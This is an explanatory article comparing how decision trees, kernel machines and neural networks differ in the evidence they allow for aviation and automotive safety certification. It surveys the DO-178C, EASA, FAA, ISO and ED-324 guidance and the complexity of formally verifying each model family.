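# How the Choice of Machine Learning Model Changes the Evidence Needed to Certify a Safety-Critical System

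## What certifying a trained model requires

Machine learning produces software from examples instead of hand-written rules. Engineers collect the examples, choose a type of model, and run a training procedure that adjusts the model's numbers until its outputs fit the examples. Manufacturers want to use such models where a wrong output can kill someone, such as in finding a runway in a camera image or warning a pilot of a collision. An authority must first approve the product and will want evidence that the model meets its requirements for every input it may receive in service.

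The choice of model affects how much evidence an applicant can give and how much work that evidence takes to produce. A decision tree with fifty leaves and a neural network with a million weights may score equally well on the same test data. An engineer can check every leaf of the tree against a requirement in an afternoon, but there may be no feasible way to check the network against the same requirement.

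Regulators use "certification" to mean a third party's written assurance that a product conforms to specified requirements. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 217 papers and found no certification method in that sense for machine-learned software. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes a later agreement between the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, and Collins Aerospace on how to show compliance for one small neural network. The network suggests cruising altitudes to a pilot, who can ignore them. More critical functions are harder to certify, and the rules for ordinary software show why.

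### How authorities approve conventional airborne software

The main document is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA publishes jointly with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. It is not law, but the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts it as one means of compliance. An applicant who chooses it should satisfy every objective that applies to the software.

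The objectives that apply depend on how much harm a failure could do. Before anyone writes code, engineers work out what would happen if each of the aircraft's functions failed and assign a design assurance level from A to E. The level determines how many objectives apply and how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives in DO-178C | Code structure that tests must cover |
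|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Statements, decisions, and each condition's independent effect |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Statements and decisions |
| C | Major | 62 | Statements |
| D | Minor | 26 | None |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | None |

The developer then works down from the requirements to the code. High-level requirements define what the software must do, and low-level requirements add enough detail for a programmer to write the code. The developer records links (traces) in both directions, so anyone can find the requirement that justifies a line of code, or the code and tests for a given requirement. The tests also come from the requirements and cover both normal and abnormal inputs.

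Requirements-based tests cannot reveal code that does something no requirement mentions. Structural coverage helps by measuring how much of the code those tests ran. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains the measures for the previous edition of the standard. For example, an alarm might be required to sound when condition A or condition B holds. One test with only A true and another with both false will switch the decision on and off, but a program that omitted B would pass both. The strictest criterion, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires evidence that each condition can change the outcome by itself, so it adds a test with only B true. For a decision with n conditions, MC/DC generally needs at least n+1 tests, whereas trying every combination needs 2ⁿ.

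Nobody calculates a probability that the software is wrong. The safety assessment treats software purely qualitatively and assumes that the work done at the assigned level is enough to keep design errors from causing a hazard, according to *AFE 87* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020), a report from an industry consortium project whose members included Airbus, Boeing, NASA and the FAA. Redman, Ward and Carrico think this assumption is arguably justified for hand-written code, where the methods have proved very effective.

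### What breaks when the behaviour comes from data

The first difficulty is specifying the requirements. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a runway detector. Nobody can describe every way a runway may look through every sensor in every kind of weather, so developers collect millions of images and hope that these complete the specification. Redman and colleagues argue that a training set is not an adequate substitute for a full specification, because it may have gaps and is not guaranteed to represent the inputs the system will meet.

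Traceability is also lost, because a trained network is a long arithmetic expression and no requirement explains why a particular weight is 0.37 rather than 0.41. Code coverage becomes meaningless too, since a single test can exercise all of a neural network's code, as Bezzecchi and colleagues note. Mislabelled training examples may have introduced behaviour that nobody intended and that no code review would show.

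These losses vary by model, which is easy to miss because most of the literature, including the part that Redman and colleagues searched, concentrates on neural networks. A decision tree has real branches, and a reviewer can read its thresholds as conditions. Some functions are also easier to specify than runway detection. For example, when a model replaces an existing formula or lookup table, that formula or table already defines precisely what the model should compute.

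Redman and colleagues conclude that the current guidance is necessary for trained models but insufficient. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants to fill the gap with "learning assurance", a planned set of actions to show that a learning process has produced a model that meets its requirements. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, still recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes.

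Redman and colleagues expect the first models in commercial aviation to be frozen, meaning that training ends before approval and the model's structure and parameters then stay under configuration control. If the operator wants the model to learn from data gathered in service, the developer retrains it on the ground and has it approved again. The model being certified is therefore a fixed function, f, which turns an input x into an output f(x).

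### Family, architecture and weights

Three successive choices determine f. The first is the model family, which is the general mathematical form. The second is the architecture, which is the structure that engineers fix before training. The third is the weights, which are the numbers that training sets. Model families differ in which parts of f belong to the architecture and which belong to the weights.

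A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, such as whether a distance is at most 2. Each answer leads to another question or to a leaf, which holds the output value. The architecture is the number of trees and their depth, and the thresholds in the questions and the values in the leaves serve as the weights. One tree is often too crude, so engineers commonly train an ensemble of tens or hundreds and add or average their outputs. In either case, the model divides the input space into boxes, and its output is constant within each box and jumps at the edges.

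A support vector machine compares a new input with examples kept from the training data, called support vectors. Its score is a weighted sum, s(x) = Σ cᵢK(xᵢ, x) + b, where the xᵢ are the support vectors, the cᵢ and b are numbers set in training, and the kernel K measures how alike two inputs are. Choosing the kernel means choosing the architecture. With a linear kernel, the score is a tilted plane. With the popular Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖xᵢ − x‖²), the score is a smooth surface that rises and falls around the support vectors. The parameter γ sets how fast similarity fades with distance.

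A neural network passes the input through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its weights, adds a constant, and applies an activation function to the total. The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive totals unchanged. The number of layers, their widths and the activation function make up the architecture. A ReLU network is linear as long as no unit switches between zero and positive, so its output consists of flat pieces that join at creases. The number of possible pieces grows very fast with the number of units.

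### The question, and a small example

For any of these models, a requirement that engineers can state precisely is a property of the form "for all x in a domain D, the output f(x) satisfies condition P." D may be the whole operational design domain (the conditions in which the authority approves the model to work) or a smaller region inside it.

Suppose a model receives a distance d and a closing speed v, each from 0 to 10, computes a score s, and issues an alert when s is positive. It must alert whenever something is close and approaching fast:

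s(d, v) > 0 for every d in [0, 2] and every v in [6, 10].

D is the rectangle of such pairs and P is "s is above 0". The property does not cover false alarms, so a useless model that always alerts would satisfy it. A real applicant would need further properties, and a proof of one is not evidence for the others.

Testing a grid of points is an obvious check, but it can miss a violation of the requirement. With a spacing of 0.1 there are 21 values of d and 41 of v, so 861 tests. Suppose the model is a deep decision tree, and one mislabelled training example has left it with a tiny leaf, covering d between 1.03 and 1.07 and v between 7.03 and 7.07, where the score is −1. No grid point falls in that leaf, so every test can pass even though the model violates the requirement. A set of 861 random points would also miss the leaf about 84 per cent of the time. A grid ten times finer, with 80,601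 points, would find this leaf but miss one covering d between 1.031 and 1.039.

Testing the model on the grid doesn't show how it behaves between the points. Suppose an engineer can show from the model's formula that the score s changes by at most L times the larger of the changes in d and v. Every point in the rectangle is within 0.05 of a grid point in both coordinates, so if all 861 scores exceed 0.05 × L, the tests and the bound together prove that s is positive throughout the rectangle. A Gaussian kernel machine and a ReLU network both have such an L, though a quickly computed estimate of it may be far too large to be useful. A tree has no such L because its output jumps, but it has finitely many leaves, so an engineer can inspect them all.

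Testing alone can settle the question if it covers every input. If d and v are 16-bit numbers, the rectangle contains roughly 344 million pairs, and a computer that evaluates a million a second finishes in under six minutes. Exhaustive testing quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. Experimental collision avoidance networks take five inputs. If each were a 16-bit number, there would be 2⁸⁰ combinations, and a machine running a billion tests a second would need 38 million years to test them all.

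### Four kinds of evidence

Testing establishes facts only about the inputs tried. It is still necessary, partly because one failing test disproves a property and partly because tests can run on the real target computer. But it cannot support the very low failure rates that aviation requires. For catastrophic failures, the usual limit is about one per billion flight hours. If a system runs for n hours without failing, in conditions that match service, one can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n per hour. Meeting that limit would therefore take about three billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years on one test rig. Redman and colleagues cite a 1993 paper by Ricky Butler and George Finelli for the same conclusion, that testing alone cannot practically provide the confidence that safety-critical uses of black-box software need.

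A formal proof uses the model's mathematics to cover all of D at once. A proof method is sound if it never reports a property as proved when the property is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, treat soundness as a requirement for every formal method, while many useful tools give up completeness for speed. In the alert example, a sound but incomplete tool might calculate that s is at least −0.3 over the rectangle. This bound neither proves nor disproves the property, since the true minimum could be +0.5. The engineer can cut the rectangle in half and run the tool on each piece, where the bound is usually tighter.

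The FAA already recognises a formal methods supplement to DO-178C, and Urban and Miné describe an analyser, Astrée, that checks programs of a few million lines for run-time errors with very few false alarms. But these tools work on hand-written code, and trained models need different ones. A proof may also be sound for exact real numbers, while the aircraft's computer rounds every result. And it covers only the formula somebody wrote, so it is little help with something nobody can define formally, such as a runway.

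When machine learning researchers call a classifier "certified", they usually mean someone has proved that its decision stays the same for all small changes to one given input, often up to some distance ε. This use of the word causes confusion because no authority has approved the classifier. For the alert model, such a result around d = 1, v = 8 with ε = 0.1 would cover 0.5% of the rectangle, and it could hold despite the faulty leaf described above. "Proved robustness" is a better name for this result, which is a property in the sense used here but with a very small D.

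A statistical bound limits, with a stated probability, how often the model will err on new data from the same source as the data used to build it. It does not guarantee a property for all inputs. Such generalisation bounds usually depend on the model's complexity and the number of examples. The bound can be correct even if the model violates the alert requirement. If inputs were spread evenly over the full range of d and v, about 16 in every million would reach the faulty leaf, and an error rate that low would look excellent. However, a statistical bound can be obtained for runway images, where no one can write the property that a proof would need.

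Run-time monitoring checks the model's output in service instead of proving the model correct. Redman and colleagues describe a monitor that checks for unsafe behaviour and switches control to a simpler backup, with both the monitor and the backup developed under existing standards. For the alert model, the monitor is one line of ordinary code that sounds the alert whenever d is at most 2 and v is at least 6, whatever the model's score. The system then meets the requirement no matter how badly the model was trained.

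This monitor works well because the requirement is a simple rule about two trusted measurements. Redman and colleagues observe that this sort of monitor works only if conventional avionics could already perform the function, so that the model adds only efficiency or accuracy. Conventional avionics cannot perform many of the functions that make machine learning attractive, and for a camera-based runway detector there may be no independent way to know that the output is wrong. The monitor must also react in time, and the backup must be good enough for every situation in which it may have to take over. If the safety case relies on the backup, the applicant pays to certify a conventional system as well as a learned one.

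## How the standards treat the choice of model

Neither the European nor the US aviation authority keeps a list of approved model families. The applicant says which model it has chosen and then produces the evidence the authority requires.

EASA has written the most detailed demands. The second version of its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, came out in March 2024 and covers systems that assist a human (level 1) and systems that work with one as a team (level 2). The paper is not law, but EASA can apply it to an individual project until formal rules exist. It consists of numbered objectives, most with "anticipated means of compliance", the kinds of evidence EASA expects to accept. The objectives on learning run from LM-01 to LM-16.

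### Choosing and describing the model

LM-01 is a single sentence stating that the applicant should describe the model's architecture. EASA expects this description in the planning documents, as a computational graph that includes any sub-models. For the alert model, the description would give the number and depth of the trees, the kernel, or the layers and their widths, depending on the type of model.

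Under LM-02, the applicant writes the choice of model down as a set of requirements before formal training starts. They cover the model family and how the model will be selected, the learning algorithm, the activation functions, the loss function (the quantity that training minimises), the starting values of the weights, and how far the resulting model can be explained. The applicant also sets acceptable levels for robustness and stability, and EASA wants the disturbances used for the stability figures to be representative of the operational design domain. For the alert model, one such requirement might be that an error of 0.05 in the measured distance never turns an alert off inside the rectangle.

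EASA wrote this list with neural networks in mind, since it includes activation functions, which trees do not have. The list covers explainability but not whether anyone can prove properties of the model. It is open-ended, so an applicant could add provability but does not have to.

EASA accepts that a developer may change the settings, or even switch to a different type of model, after poor results on the validation data.

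LM-07-SL comes closest to a preference between models. (The suffix marks supervised learning, in which every training example carries its correct answer.) The applicant should account for the trade-off between bias and variance when selecting the family. Suppose a developer trains the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh sample of data. Bias is the gap between the average prediction and the truth, and variance is how much the predictions scatter from one training to the next. For squared error, the two add up in a simple way:

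expected error = bias² + variance + noise in the data.

A linear score for the alert model has three parameters to fit, so retraining barely changes it, but it will be wrong wherever the true boundary curves. A deep decision tree can fit almost any boundary, but it will also fit mislabelled examples.

EASA wants a model family complex enough to keep bias low but not so complex that variance becomes too high. The applicant estimates both, for instance by holding back part of the data or by resampling it. The applicant usually selects the model with the lowest validation error. However, EASA allows a simpler model with higher bias if it meets the performance requirements, because simpler models are usually easier to train and explain and may generalise better.

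Those reasons do not include ease of proof, although it can be the largest benefit. Suppose training produces the score s(d, v) = 0.4v − d. The score falls as the distance d grows and rises with the closing speed v, so its lowest value over the rectangle is 0.4, at d = 2 and v = 6. That one evaluation proves that the model alerts on every input in the rectangle. A more flexible model might raise fewer false alarms, but one evaluation would not be enough to establish its behaviour over the whole rectangle.

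An applicant who buys a model faces fewer requirements on model choice. For an off-the-shelf model, EASA drops LM-02 and lets the applicant rely on the supplier's documents for much of the rest. If the model arrives already converted into a software library and verified on a target computer, EASA also drops most checks on the trained model but keeps those on the installed version. The applicant must still analyse whether the model suits the function and deactivate any functions it does not use. Deactivating unused functions makes sense for a product with separable features, but it is much less clear what this would mean for a neural network whose units all contribute to every output. An applicant who retrains a bought model on new data must still meet the learning objectives, including LM-02.

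### What the verification objectives ask of each family

LM-10 requires the applicant to check the trained model's behaviour against its requirements. EASA recommends tests derived from the requirements, plus an analysis to confirm that the tests cover every requirement. This follows the DO-178C approach but omits structural coverage.

EASA compensates in LM-16 by asking for coverage of the operational design domain, with performance evaluated over all pairs of its parameters. Five parameters, each divided into ten bands, give 100,000 combinations, but about 120 well-chosen tests can pair every band of each parameter with every band of every other parameter. That is few enough tests to run on any model. But they can miss a fault that appears only when three parameters take particular values together, and they would almost certainly miss the tiny faulty leaf in the alert tree, since that leaf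 is far narrower than any band.

LM-11 concerns the stability of the learning algorithm. The applicant studies what happens to the model when some training examples change or are mislabelled, or when training starts from different random values. This analysis could expose the faulty leaf, which exists only because of one mislabelled example and disappears when the developer removes that example and retrains. But the engineer has to compare the two trees leaf by leaf, because comparing their outputs on random inputs would almost never show a difference. Retraining a neural network from a new random start typically changes all its weights, so the engineer can compare only the networks' outputs.

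LM-12 covers how stable the trained model is when its inputs fluctuate in service, for example through sensor noise, and EASA wants this verified across the whole operational design domain. For a Gaussian kernel machine or a ReLU network, a tight enough bound on how fast the score changes limits the effect of noise across that domain. A single decision tree has no such bound, but an engineer can list every threshold and work out which inputs are close enough to one for sensor error to push them across it. Where neither method works, the applicant has to rely on testing.

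LM-13 covers robustness in adverse conditions. The applicant tests edge cases such as snow or fog for a camera, inputs outside the design domain, and "adversarial" inputs, which are chosen to cause errors. EASA calls formal methods promising for this but adds that "those methods appear to be limited to local evaluations". A local evaluation covers a small neighbourhood around one input, as do the proved robustness results in the machine learning literature.

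This is a fair description of large neural networks, but it is wrong for a small tree or for the flat score above, where a proof over the whole rectangle takes minutes by hand. EASA wrote one sentence about formal methods for all of machine learning, and an applicant with a simple model who took it literally would leave out their best evidence.

EASA also suggests only a modest use for these methods. A solver for mixed-integer linear programming, optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers, can search for an input that makes the model fail. The developer adds the failures to the data and trains again. Finding faults this way does not prove that none remain. Retraining also produces a new model, and EASA warns that revisiting the data or the training in response to test results may spoil the test data, so that the applicant has to collect a new independent set.

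EASA expected a research project called MLEAP to refine what the agency would accept under LM-13. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* announced the final report, from a consortium of Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the verification company Numalis. One of the report's three subjects was how to measure the robustness of models.

LM-15 ends the learning stage with a description of the finished model, which the software engineers then work from. For a small decision tree, this description is a page of thresholds that a reviewer can read, while for a neural network it is a file of numbers.

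Explainability requirements add to the work of certifying an opaque model. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues' reading of the EASA papers, developers and certifiers need enough insight to trace and justify what the model does, and choosing a more interpretable architecture is one way to get it. If full insight isn't possible, EASA expects extra safety measures to cover the remaining risk.

### EASA's draft rules and the draft industry standard

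EASA is turning the concept paper into regulation. It published its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). EASA describes the proposal as detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. The rulemaking is based on Issue 02 and may amend regulations ranging from aircrew licensing to aerodromes.

The proposal distinguishes between ways of learning, not model families. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that it covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and that a second proposal would tie the general framework to the rules of each aviation domain. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported in September that EASA was moving towards those domain-specific requirements, so neither proposal binds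 applicants yet.

EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. The proposal adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and logic, to the guidance. It also adds level 3 systems, which may operate with no human present.

Industry is preparing its own standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, which is meant to do for machine learning what DO-178C does for ordinary software. In August 2025 its drafters told the FAA that a first ballot had drawn about 1,800 comments and that they aimed to publish in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). They missed that date, and in late October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December.

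The draft applies only to models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service. It covers systems only up to design assurance level C, with corresponding limits for air traffic control equipment. The applicant first does the usual safety assessment and cannot use the standard if the result is level A or B. SAE International and EUROCAE describe the limit as a precaution against the uncertainties of a novel technology. They plan to cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in a second issue.

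EASA's limits are similar. It does not accept models that learn in service, and it restricts unsupervised learning to level D, partly because statistical guarantees are harder to give for it. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote the agency as initially accepting only applications whose machine learning parts contain no level A or B items. Placing the model inside a larger system does not lower its level. If a missed alert in the running example counted as a hazardous failure, the alert model would be level B and could not use either route, whether it was a network with a million weights or a tree with three leaves.

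### The FAA's case-by-case route

The FAA settles new questions through issue papers, which record what it and one applicant have agreed about one project, rather than by drafting general objectives. The applicant submits a description of the model, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results, and the two sides work out what evidence is sufficient. The first such agreement for a neural network was for the cruise altitude adviser. The applicant therefore proposes the model family, and the FAA has no rule for or against any particular one.

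An issue paper can fit the required evidence to the model. For example, an applicant with a small tree could offer a complete proof in place of some of the statistical evidence that a network would need. But each issue paper is written for one project, so other companies cannot count on the same terms. Bezzecchi and colleagues urge both authorities to publish more detailed papers for common uses, and warn that without a shared process companies will have to do the certification work twice.

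The FAA also has doubts about ED-324. It thinks the draft puts too much weight on the development process and too little on the finished model. In meetings with industry it has listed the characteristics it wants applicants to turn into requirements and measure:

- how precisely the model's output matches the expected output,
- its behaviour inside and outside the operational design domain,
- the expected error in use,
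- a statistical level of confidence in the output,
- the sensitivity of the output to changes in the input,
- how completely the data cover the valid inputs.

The FAA defines terms such as sensitivity for any model, but they don't mean the same thing for every family of models. It defines sensitivity as the change in the output when the input changes slightly. For a Gaussian kernel machine, an engineer can calculate this by differentiating the score. In a ReLU network, sensitivity is constant within each linear region. A tree has zero sensitivity everywhere except at the edges of its leaves, so an applicant who measured it at a few thousand sample points would probably get zero each time and miss the only places where the output changes. For a tree, the useful measurements are how far the operating points lie from the nearest threshold and how much the output jumps when the input crosses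 it.

### Road vehicles and general standards

Car makers work under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. It grades hazards from ASIL A to ASIL D (automotive safety integrity levels, with D the strictest). Part 6, which covers software, has tables showing how strongly the standard recommends each design and testing method at each level. For example, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is recommended up to ASIL C and highly recommended at ASIL D.

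The tables do not mention model families, but they assume hand-written code, which unintentionally favours some families. The value of coverage evidence depends on both the family and how the model is coded. If an engineer exports the alert tree as nested if-statements, each split tests a single condition, so covering all the branches also satisfies MC/DC. A tree with fifty leaves needs at least fifty tests, each exercising a different part of the model's behaviour. An ensemble of a hundred such trees might also reach full coverage with little more than fifty tests, because every test passes through one leaf in each tree, but those tests would try only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of leaves. If the engineer instead stores the single tree as a table of thresholds that a short loop reads, a handful of tests covers all the code, and coverage is as uninformative as it is for a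 neural network.

In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), Rick Salay and Krzysztof Czarnecki judged whether each requirement in Part 6 could apply to supervised learning and proposed new ones where they found gaps. In an earlier analysis with Rodrigo Queiroz, they had found that some of the prescribed techniques favor imperative programming languages, in which a program is a sequence of explicit commands. They suggested that the standard should state the intent behind a technique instead of its details. This would help applicants using any model family, since inspecting a tree's leaves and formally proving a property of a network could serve the same intent.

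ISO/PAS 8800, the newer document, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles and came out in late 2024. *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (Embedded Computing Design, 2026) describes it as extending ISO 26262 without replacing it. Developers must define the operational design domain, show that the system enforces its limits at run time, account for where the training data came from, and argue that the system behaves safely over a representative range of real conditions. That argument rests mainly on observed performance, so a car maker gains less from using a provable model than one might expect. The article discusses neural networks that recognise pedestrians, for which proof is rarely available.

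ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report on functional safety and AI for industry in general, sorts AI technology by how well existing safety standards can deal with it. Class I is technology that engineers can develop and review under the existing standards. For class II, the existing standards fall short, but other methods can make up the difference. For class III, no adequate set of methods is known. This scheme comes closer than any of the aviation texts to grading models by the evidence that can be produced for them. Models from the same family may fall into different classes. A short decision tree written out as rules plausibly belongs in class I, but a large ensemble of trees may not. The planned successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to set requirements, whereas the report is only descriptive.

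Unlike the other standards, ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) names a model family, as it covers only neural networks. It explains how to select and apply formal methods to prove robustness properties, such as the stability of a classifier's decision over a region of inputs. It does not recommend neural networks over other models, but a manufacturer using a kernel machine or a tree ensemble has no equivalent document to cite, even where the proof would be easier.

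The University of York's guidance, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, 2021), leaves the choice of model to developers. They build a structured safety argument in stages, and at the model learning stage they log their main decisions, including which type of model they chose and why. Bezzecchi and colleagues list AMLAS among the sources that the drafters of ED-324 considered.

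| Document | Model families named | What it leaves out or restricts |
|---|---|---|
| EASA, Issue 02 | Neural networks as examples; any family allowed | Learning in service; unsupervised learning above level D |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 draft | None preferred | Levels A and B; anything except frozen, supervised models |
| FAA issue papers | Whatever the applicant proposes | Decided case by case; frozen models first |
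| ISO 26262, Part 6 | None | Written for hand-written code |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | None preferred | Road vehicles only |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | None; sorts technology into three classes | No known adequate methods for class III |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Neural networks only | All other families |
| AMLAS | Any, with recorded reasons | No family barred |

### Should the rules favour simpler models?

None of these texts bars a model family, and only EASA's LM-07-SL says anything in favour of simple models. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* collected mixed reactions to the draft European rules from several organisations. The regulatory team at CAE, a flight training company, described the proposal as a set of technology-independent requirements meant to ensure that a system is safe. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants "black box" systems kept out of safety-critical uses if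 nobody can understand or track how they reach their outputs. Read strictly, that would rule out most neural networks.

There are good reasons for standards to stay neutral between model families. Family is a poor guide to how hard a model is to check. A rule that favoured trees would make it easy to certify an ensemble of five hundred deep trees and hard to certify a network with ten units, though the network may be far easier to analyse. A rule based on size would do better, but engineers would need a different measure of size for each family and a way to compare them. Techniques also change faster than regulations, and EASA had to widen its guidance only two years after Issue 02.

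The stronger argument against requiring simple models is that they cannot do some tasks. A decision tree with fifty leaves, for example, cannot find a runway in a camera image. EASA notes that some AI applications reduce existing risks or allow safety improvements that conventional methods could not deliver. Rules that required simple models would keep those functions off aircraft, and no one could tell whether that was safer without knowing what the functions would have prevented.

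The case for standards to prefer simpler models is strongest when a simple model and a complex one both meet the performance requirements. This may often happen, since many proposed models take a few measured quantities as input and replace a formula or a table. The complex model then needs more evidence but offers no additional benefit that the requirements call for. Standards that express no preference leave the applicant to notice this. An engineering team that already has tools for neural networks may well choose one out of habit and learn two years later how much work it takes to verify.

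Neutrally worded objectives can still favor some model families, and applicants discover this by trying to meet them. EASA observes that aviation's high safety standards are pushing some applicants back towards knowledge-based systems, although no rule requires it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) criticizes EASA for setting objectives such as LM-01 without specifying the tools or processes for meeting them. An applicant choosing between model families therefore has to guess what each will cost to certify.

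Neutrality seems hardest to defend in the cap at level C. The cap applies equally to a tree that an engineer can check leaf by leaf and a network that nobody can check this way, because both learned from data. Yet the uncertainty that the cap guards against is much smaller for the tree. An applicant might avoid the cap by using training only to suggest the rules, then having engineers review each leaf and adopt it as an ordinary software requirement under DO-178C. It is unclear whether an authority would accept this for a level B function. The decision would probably depend on how well the engineers could justify each threshold without relying on the data.

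A cautious change would be to add provability to the list in LM-02. The applicant would state which properties it expects to prove for the chosen model family, over how much of the operational design domain, and why a model that allows more to be proved would not do the job. The applicant for a camera system could answer that no simpler model can detect a runway. The applicant for the alert model could not give that answer, and would have to explain why it did not choose a score that can be verified with one evaluation.

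## How hard each model family is to verify in theory

If applicants had to state, before training a model, what they could prove about it, they would need a way to predict this. Computational complexity theory, which studies how the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size, provides part of the prediction.

### Fast methods and NP-completeness

A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n². If a method takes n² steps, doubling n quadruples the work. If it takes 2ⁿ steps, adding just one element to the problem doubles the work.

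NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" can be confirmed in polynomial time, given the right evidence. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true. Anyone can check a proposed choice quickly, but n variables allow 2ⁿ choices. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method that works on every formula, and most researchers think none exists, though nobody has proved it. Satisfiability is NP-complete, which means that it is in NP and every problem in NP can be quickly translated into it, so a fast method for satisfiability would solve them all. Researchers show that another problem is at least as hard by quickly translating satisfiability into it.

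The basic verification question is whether any input in a given box produces a forbidden output. In the alert example, the box is the rectangle of close, fast approaches, and any score of 0 or less is forbidden. If the answer is yes, the offending input proves it, and an authority can check that input immediately. The applicant hopes the answer is no. When the question is NP-complete, nobody knows how to guarantee a short proof of a "no", so the evidence that a property holds may be very long as well as slow to find.

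### Forbidden outputs, family by family

For a linear model, such as the score 0.4v − d, one pass over the coefficients finds the corner of the box with the lowest score. Checking every leaf of a single decision tree takes time proportional to its size, and the list of leaves is a proof that the authority can recheck.

An ensemble adds up its trees' outputs, so the other trees may make up for a low value in one, and a verification program may have to check combinations of leaves. The number of combinations can be as large as the product of the trees' leaf counts, an upper bound that *Free Lunch in the Forest* (2024) uses in a proof about pruning ensembles. For a hundred trees with fifty leaves each, the product is about 10¹⁷⁰.

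*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) proves that deciding whether a tree ensemble can produce a positive score is NP-complete. The proof starts from a formula of m clauses, each of which needs at least one of three conditions to hold. Each clause becomes a tree that tests its three variables. The leaf where all three conditions fail has the value −m, and every other leaf has the value 1. The total is m if every clause is satisfied and −1 or less if any clause fails, so the ensemble can produce a positive score exactly when the formula has a solution. Because each tree tests only three variables, the problem stays NP-complete even when depth is limited to three, although other restrictions on an ensemble can make it easier.

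The proof needs many inputs, but the alert model has only two, d and v. A hundred trees with fifty leaves each contain 4,900 thresholds, which cut the plane into at most about six million cells. The ensemble's output is constant on each cell, so a computer can check them all. With five inputs, the same number of thresholds could make about 9 × 10¹⁴ cells.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) stated in *Reluplex* that verifying ReLU networks is also NP-complete. The difficulty is that each unit can be on or off. Once every unit's state is fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming (optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints) answers the question in polynomial time. But n units allow up to 2ⁿ patterns of on and off units. The networks they tested, prototypes for aircraft collision avoidance, had 300 units, which allow up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns.

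Katz and colleagues' NP-completeness theorem was right, but its proof had gaps. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, point out that the proof used an offending input as the clue without showing that it could be written down in a reasonable number of digits. They use the on-off pattern as the clue instead. They also repair the part of the translation that was supposed to force inputs to be true or false but let other values through. Their paper extends *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), which had already shown that one hidden layer is enough for hardness, as are weights limited to zero, one positive value and one negative value.

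### How a network can encode a formula

The one-layer proof is short enough to sketch. Take the formula

(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c).

Let the variables be inputs between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and build a network that computes

y = |a − ½| + |b − ½| + |c − ½| − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) − ReLU(a + b − c − 1).

Each absolute value takes two ReLU units, because |a − ½| = ReLU(a − ½) + ReLU(½ − a). The network therefore has eight units in one hidden layer.

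Each absolute value is at most ½ and reaches ½ only when its input is exactly 0 or 1. At a corner of the box, the fourth term subtracts 1 if all three inputs are 0, the only choice that makes the first clause false, and otherwise subtracts nothing. The fifth term does the same for a = 1, b = 1, c = 0, the only choice that makes the second clause false. So the output can reach 1.5 only at a corner that satisfies both clauses, such as a = 1, b = 0, c = 0. The network can output 1.5 if and only if the formula can be true.

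A formula with n variables and m clauses needs 2n + m units, so the translation takes polynomial time. A verifier that always gave a correct yes or no in polynomial time would therefore solve satisfiability in polynomial time.

Training would hardly ever produce such neat weights. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, added small random noise to every weight of networks like this one. Unless randomised algorithms can solve NP-complete problems quickly, no sound and complete verifier has a polynomial expected running time on every network with this noise. Soltanalian says that this does not make typical trained networks hard to verify.

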